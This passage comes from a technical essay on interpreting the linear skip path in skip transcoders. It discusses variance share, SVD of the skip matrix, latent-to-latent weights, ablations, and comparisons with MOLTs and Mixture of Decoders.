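The simplest measurement is the path's share of the output variance:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_{\text{skip}}(x - \bar x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar y\|^2}$$

Here $y$ is the MLP layer's output, and the bars denote means. In a fully trained skip transcoder, $S$ is also exactly how much FVU rises if one replaces the path's output with its mean on every token. The transcoder's remaining error is uncorrelated with the input, and therefore with the variation this replacement removes, so their squared sizes add. A transcoder with an FVU of 0.135 and $S = 0.3$ would have an FVU of 0.435 after this replacement.

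$S$ can be larger than one, because the latents may carry a linear part that the path cancels. In the earlier example of a single ReLU, one exact solution has a skip weight of 0 and an $S$ of 0, and another has a skip weight of 1 and an $S$ of 2.9. $S$ is therefore worth reporting together with the variance that the best linear fit to the layer explains, which doesn't depend on how training split the computation between the path and the latents.

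No one seems to have published $S$ for a trained skip transcoder. In the Pythia 160M results of Paulo and colleagues, adding the path lowered FVU by at most 0.13 in any of the six layers, but this doesn't give $S$ because it compares two transcoders whose latents were trained separately. Removing the path from one trained transcoder could raise FVU by much more.

### Singular values, eigenvalues and rank

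A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into components that each respond to one input direction and write to one output direction. Applying an SVD to $W_{\text{skip}}$ was proposed in 2025, without results, and nobody appears to have done this since.

An SVD of the bare matrix would ignore how much the input varies in each direction. It is better to include the covariance of the input, $Q = \mathrm{Cov}(x)$:

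$$W_{\text{skip}}\,Q^{1/2} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The squares of the $\sigma_i$ then add up to the path's variance, so each component has a definite share of it. Component $i$ takes the dot product of $x$ with $Q^{-1/2}v_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. Like a latent, it has an input direction and an output direction, but it has no threshold and its value can be negative. A researcher could try to label it in the usual way, from the passages where the dot product is largest and, separately, those where it is most negative.

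By the same argument as for $S$, if one keeps only the first $r$ components and corrects the bias, FVU becomes

$$\mathrm{FVU}_r = \mathrm{FVU} + \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar y\|^2}\sum_{i > r}\sigma_i^2$$

One decomposition therefore shows how many components matter, without retraining. If twenty components carried nearly all the variance in Pythia 160M, describing the unlabelled matrix would mean labelling those twenty, but if it took five hundred, there would be little hope of describing the matrix one component at a time.

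One could also limit the rank during training by making $W_{\text{skip}}$ the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d$ matrix. For Pythia 160M, a path of rank 32 would have 49,152 weights instead of 589,824. Limiting the rank would also allow a fairer comparison with plain transcoders. A path of rank $r$ amounts to $r$ units that are active on every token, so one can add $r$ to L0. A skip transcoder with 32 active latents and a path of rank 32 should then be compared with a plain transcoder with 64 active latents, not 32. No such comparison appears to have been published.

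An SVD of the skip matrix can tell some of the four operations in the example apart, but the eigenvalues of $I + W_{\text{skip}}$, which describe the residual stream after the layer, add something it misses. For the matrices in the first table (with no covariance, to keep the numbers simple):

| Operation | Singular values of $W_{\text{skip}}$ | Direction written, relative to direction read | Eigenvalues of $I + W_{\text{skip}}$ |
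|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1, 0 | perpendicular | 1, 1 |
| Amplify | 0.5, 0 | the same | 1.5, 1 |
| Rotate | 1.41, 1.41 | 135° away | $i$, $-i$ |
| Cancel | 1, 0 | opposite | 0, 1 |

The rotation has two equal singular values, so the SVD can't single out any pair of directions, but the complex eigenvalues identify the rotation. The copying has the same eigenvalues as no operation, so only the SVD reveals it. To test the view of McDougall and colleagues, one would look for carry-through in eigenvalues that differ from one, and for new connections in strong components that write perpendicular to what they read. If there is normalization before the layer, the second matrix must be $I + W_{\text{skip}}N$, where $N$ is the normalization at some typical scale.

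Both decompositions are limited because their singular directions are perpendicular by construction, while the features of a model in superposition are not. A single component may well mix several features, so it could be hard to label even if the matrix has an orderly structure.

The joint study cites a method by Bushnaq and others that applies SVD to the Jacobians of a model's layers and needs no transcoder. $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the part of a transcoder's Jacobian that stays the same on every token, so it needs to be decomposed only once. Belrose and Rigg removed the strongest components of a fitted linear map, but their network classified images of digits.

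### Weights between latents

Instead of looking for directions in the matrix, one can use the directions that already have labels. For a latent $s$ before the layer and a latent $t$ after it, the weight through the path is

$$\omega_{s \to t} = e_t^\top\,W_{\text{skip}}\,d_s$$

This is the input-independent weight that Dunefsky and colleagues used, $e_t \cdot d_s$, with the skip matrix inserted between the two vectors. In the example, the copying matrix gives a weight of 1 from "surname" to "citation", where the direct weight is 0. The cancelling matrix gives $-1$ from "surname" to "person", where the direct weight is 1. Listing the direct weight beside the weight through the skip matrix would therefore show the cancellation, which is not visible in the graph.

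With 16,384 latents on each side, there are 268 million pairs, which is too many to examine, and most of their weights are meaningless. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04, and the largest of 16,384 such products would be around 0.14. A latent can therefore have its strongest weights with latents that never fire in the same text, a problem known as interference.

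The closest experiment suggests the problem is serious. In the Anthropic report on sparse mixtures of linear transforms, Lindsey and colleagues computed the same product with one of their learned transforms in place of $W_{\text{skip}}$, using SAE latents from before and after the layer. They found the strongest pairs of latents hard to interpret and presumed this was due to interference.

A remedy is to weight each pair by how its latents behave on real text, for instance by averaging $z_s\,\omega_{s\to t}$ over the tokens where $t$ is active. Pairs whose latents never fire together then drop out. The list now depends on the input, but it covers a whole corpus, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt.

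### Removing the path on a prompt

Ablation removes a component to see what changes. A coarse ablation of the skip path takes one layer and token, replaces $W_{\text{skip}}x$ with its mean, keeps the error term, and lets the later layers recompute. The change in the log probability of the next token shows how much the path mattered there. This change may overstate the path's importance if the path was cancelling a linear part of the latents' output.

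The fine version removes only the skip path's output for one latent's signal, the vector $z_s W_{\text{skip}}d_s$. If a graph has a strong edge from "surname" to "citation" and this removal deactivates the citation latent, the connection depends on the layer in between, even though the graph shows no node there.

Neither version tests whether the original layer does the same thing. For that, one can subtract the surname signal from the input of the original MLP layer and compare

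$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{MLP}(x - z_s d_s) \qquad \text{with} \qquad f(x) - f(x - z_s d_s)$$

where $f$ is the skip transcoder. If no latent of that layer changes, the second difference is just $z_s W_{\text{skip}}d_s$. Repeating this on many passages would show more than an average match. Suppose the original layer copied the surname signal inside citations and ignored it on birth certificates. The fixed matrix would then be too weak in the first kind of text and too strong in the second, and the pattern of the mismatches would reveal the condition that the path leaves out.

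These methods require no new theory and little computing power, but no published study appears to have applied any of them to a trained skip transcoder.

### Linearly predictable error in SAEs

Researchers tried to separate linear from nonlinear error before the skip transcoder was introduced. In 2024, Engels and colleagues could not linearly predict about half of an SAE's error vector. They called this half the "nonlinear error" and treated it as a different kind of error, one that might not consist of features a larger SAE would learn.

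Fitting a linear map to a plain transcoder's errors would show how much of that error an affine path could remove after training. Joint training gives a rough idea. On Pythia 160M, excluding the first layer, skip transcoders had 24% to 51% less error than plain ones, which is not far below the figure for SAEs.

But the resemblance is partly accidental. An SAE's target is its own input, which is trivially a linear function of the input. If the SAE lacks a latent for some rare feature, a linear map can still recover some of that feature from the activation. Linearly predictable error in an SAE can therefore result from an incomplete dictionary alone. A transcoder's target is the output of a nonlinear layer, so linearly predictable error there means that the layer has a linear part the latents missed.

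For a skip transcoder, such a fit is mainly a check on training, because at the optimum all the remaining error is what Engels and colleagues called nonlinear. McDougall and colleagues list the search for "truly nonlinear features" in this "dark matter" among the open problems their release might help with, and no fixed matrix can contribute to that search.

### Linear maps that switch on and off

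In the digit example, a fixed matrix can't add two digits that both vary, because the rotation of the first depends on the second. The transcoder then needs a latent for each pair of digits, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues report for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)". Covering every one-digit sum this way takes a hundred latents, whereas ten rotations, each active for one value of the second digit, would be enough.

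This motivated their sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), whose matrices switch on and off with the input. The sparsity penalty on each transform grows with the size of its matrix. Their best configuration for Claude 3.5 Haiku had two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every transform of rank 512.

On the middle layer of that model, the smallest MOLTs had a better trade-off between error and L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The largest of these transcoders had about ten million latents. The transcoders' results levelled off as they grew, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning could explain this.

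L0 favors MOLTs here because it counts active transforms but ignores their rank. By the proportions above, the average transform has a rank of 83, and high-rank transforms fire more often than low-rank ones. Ten active transforms can thus respond to more than 800 directions in the input, while ten active latents respond to ten. A skip transcoder has the same advantage over a plain one, since L0 leaves out the rank of its linear path. Unlike that path, though, a MOLT's matrices come with activation conditions that a person can read. Lindsey and colleagues found these conditions about as interpretable as those of transcoder latents, and mention one transform that is active on full stops and another on Spanish text.

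An attribution graph can then show which transforms carried each edge. In the first example of this section, the edge from "surname" to "citation" would have a label such as "through the transform for parentheses", whereas a skip transcoder shows only the edge. In practice the labels are often less helpful. Many edges ran through transforms that select words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one case a "France" latent fed a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform, which adds little information.

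Lindsey and colleagues note that MOLTs resemble skip transcoders, but their measurements compare MOLTs with plain transcoders. The joint study leaves the advantages and disadvantages of such mixtures open.

Oldfield and colleagues directly compared the Mixture of Decoders, a close relative, with plain and skip transcoders. They trained all three on 480 million tokens for GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. The Mixture of Decoders raised the language model's loss least at every level of sparsity. Its units were competitive with transcoder latents at picking out known concepts and at steering. In the steering test, a researcher strengthened one unit and two language models judged whether the generated text acquired a common theme.

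This result says less about conditional linear maps than it seems to, because the maps in a Mixture of Decoders don't act on the layer's input. The design computes

$$\hat y = (C^\top a) \odot (D^\top h), \qquad h = \phi(E^\top x)$$

where $a$ holds the few active expert coefficients and $h$ is a dense hidden layer as wide as the original MLP's. Suppose a single expert were always active, with a coefficient of one and a row of ones in $C$. The formula would then reduce to $D^\top\phi(E^\top x)$, which is an ordinary MLP layer. With the original weights for $E$ and $D$, it would have no error and one active unit, and it would explain nothing.

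Trained models don't go that far, and Oldfield and colleagues could suppress the shared expert with only a small loss in performance. Still, they found that versions with the original model's type of nonlinearity were much more accurate than versions with ReLU, which suggests that the dense hidden layer performs much of the computation. Unlike a skip transcoder, which can hide only a fixed linear map, a Mixture of Decoders can hide a nonlinear one.

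A fairer comparison of skip transcoders and MOLTs would count, for both, the rank of every matrix that is active on a token. If a MOLT had lower error under this count, the gain would have to come from switching its matrices on and off.
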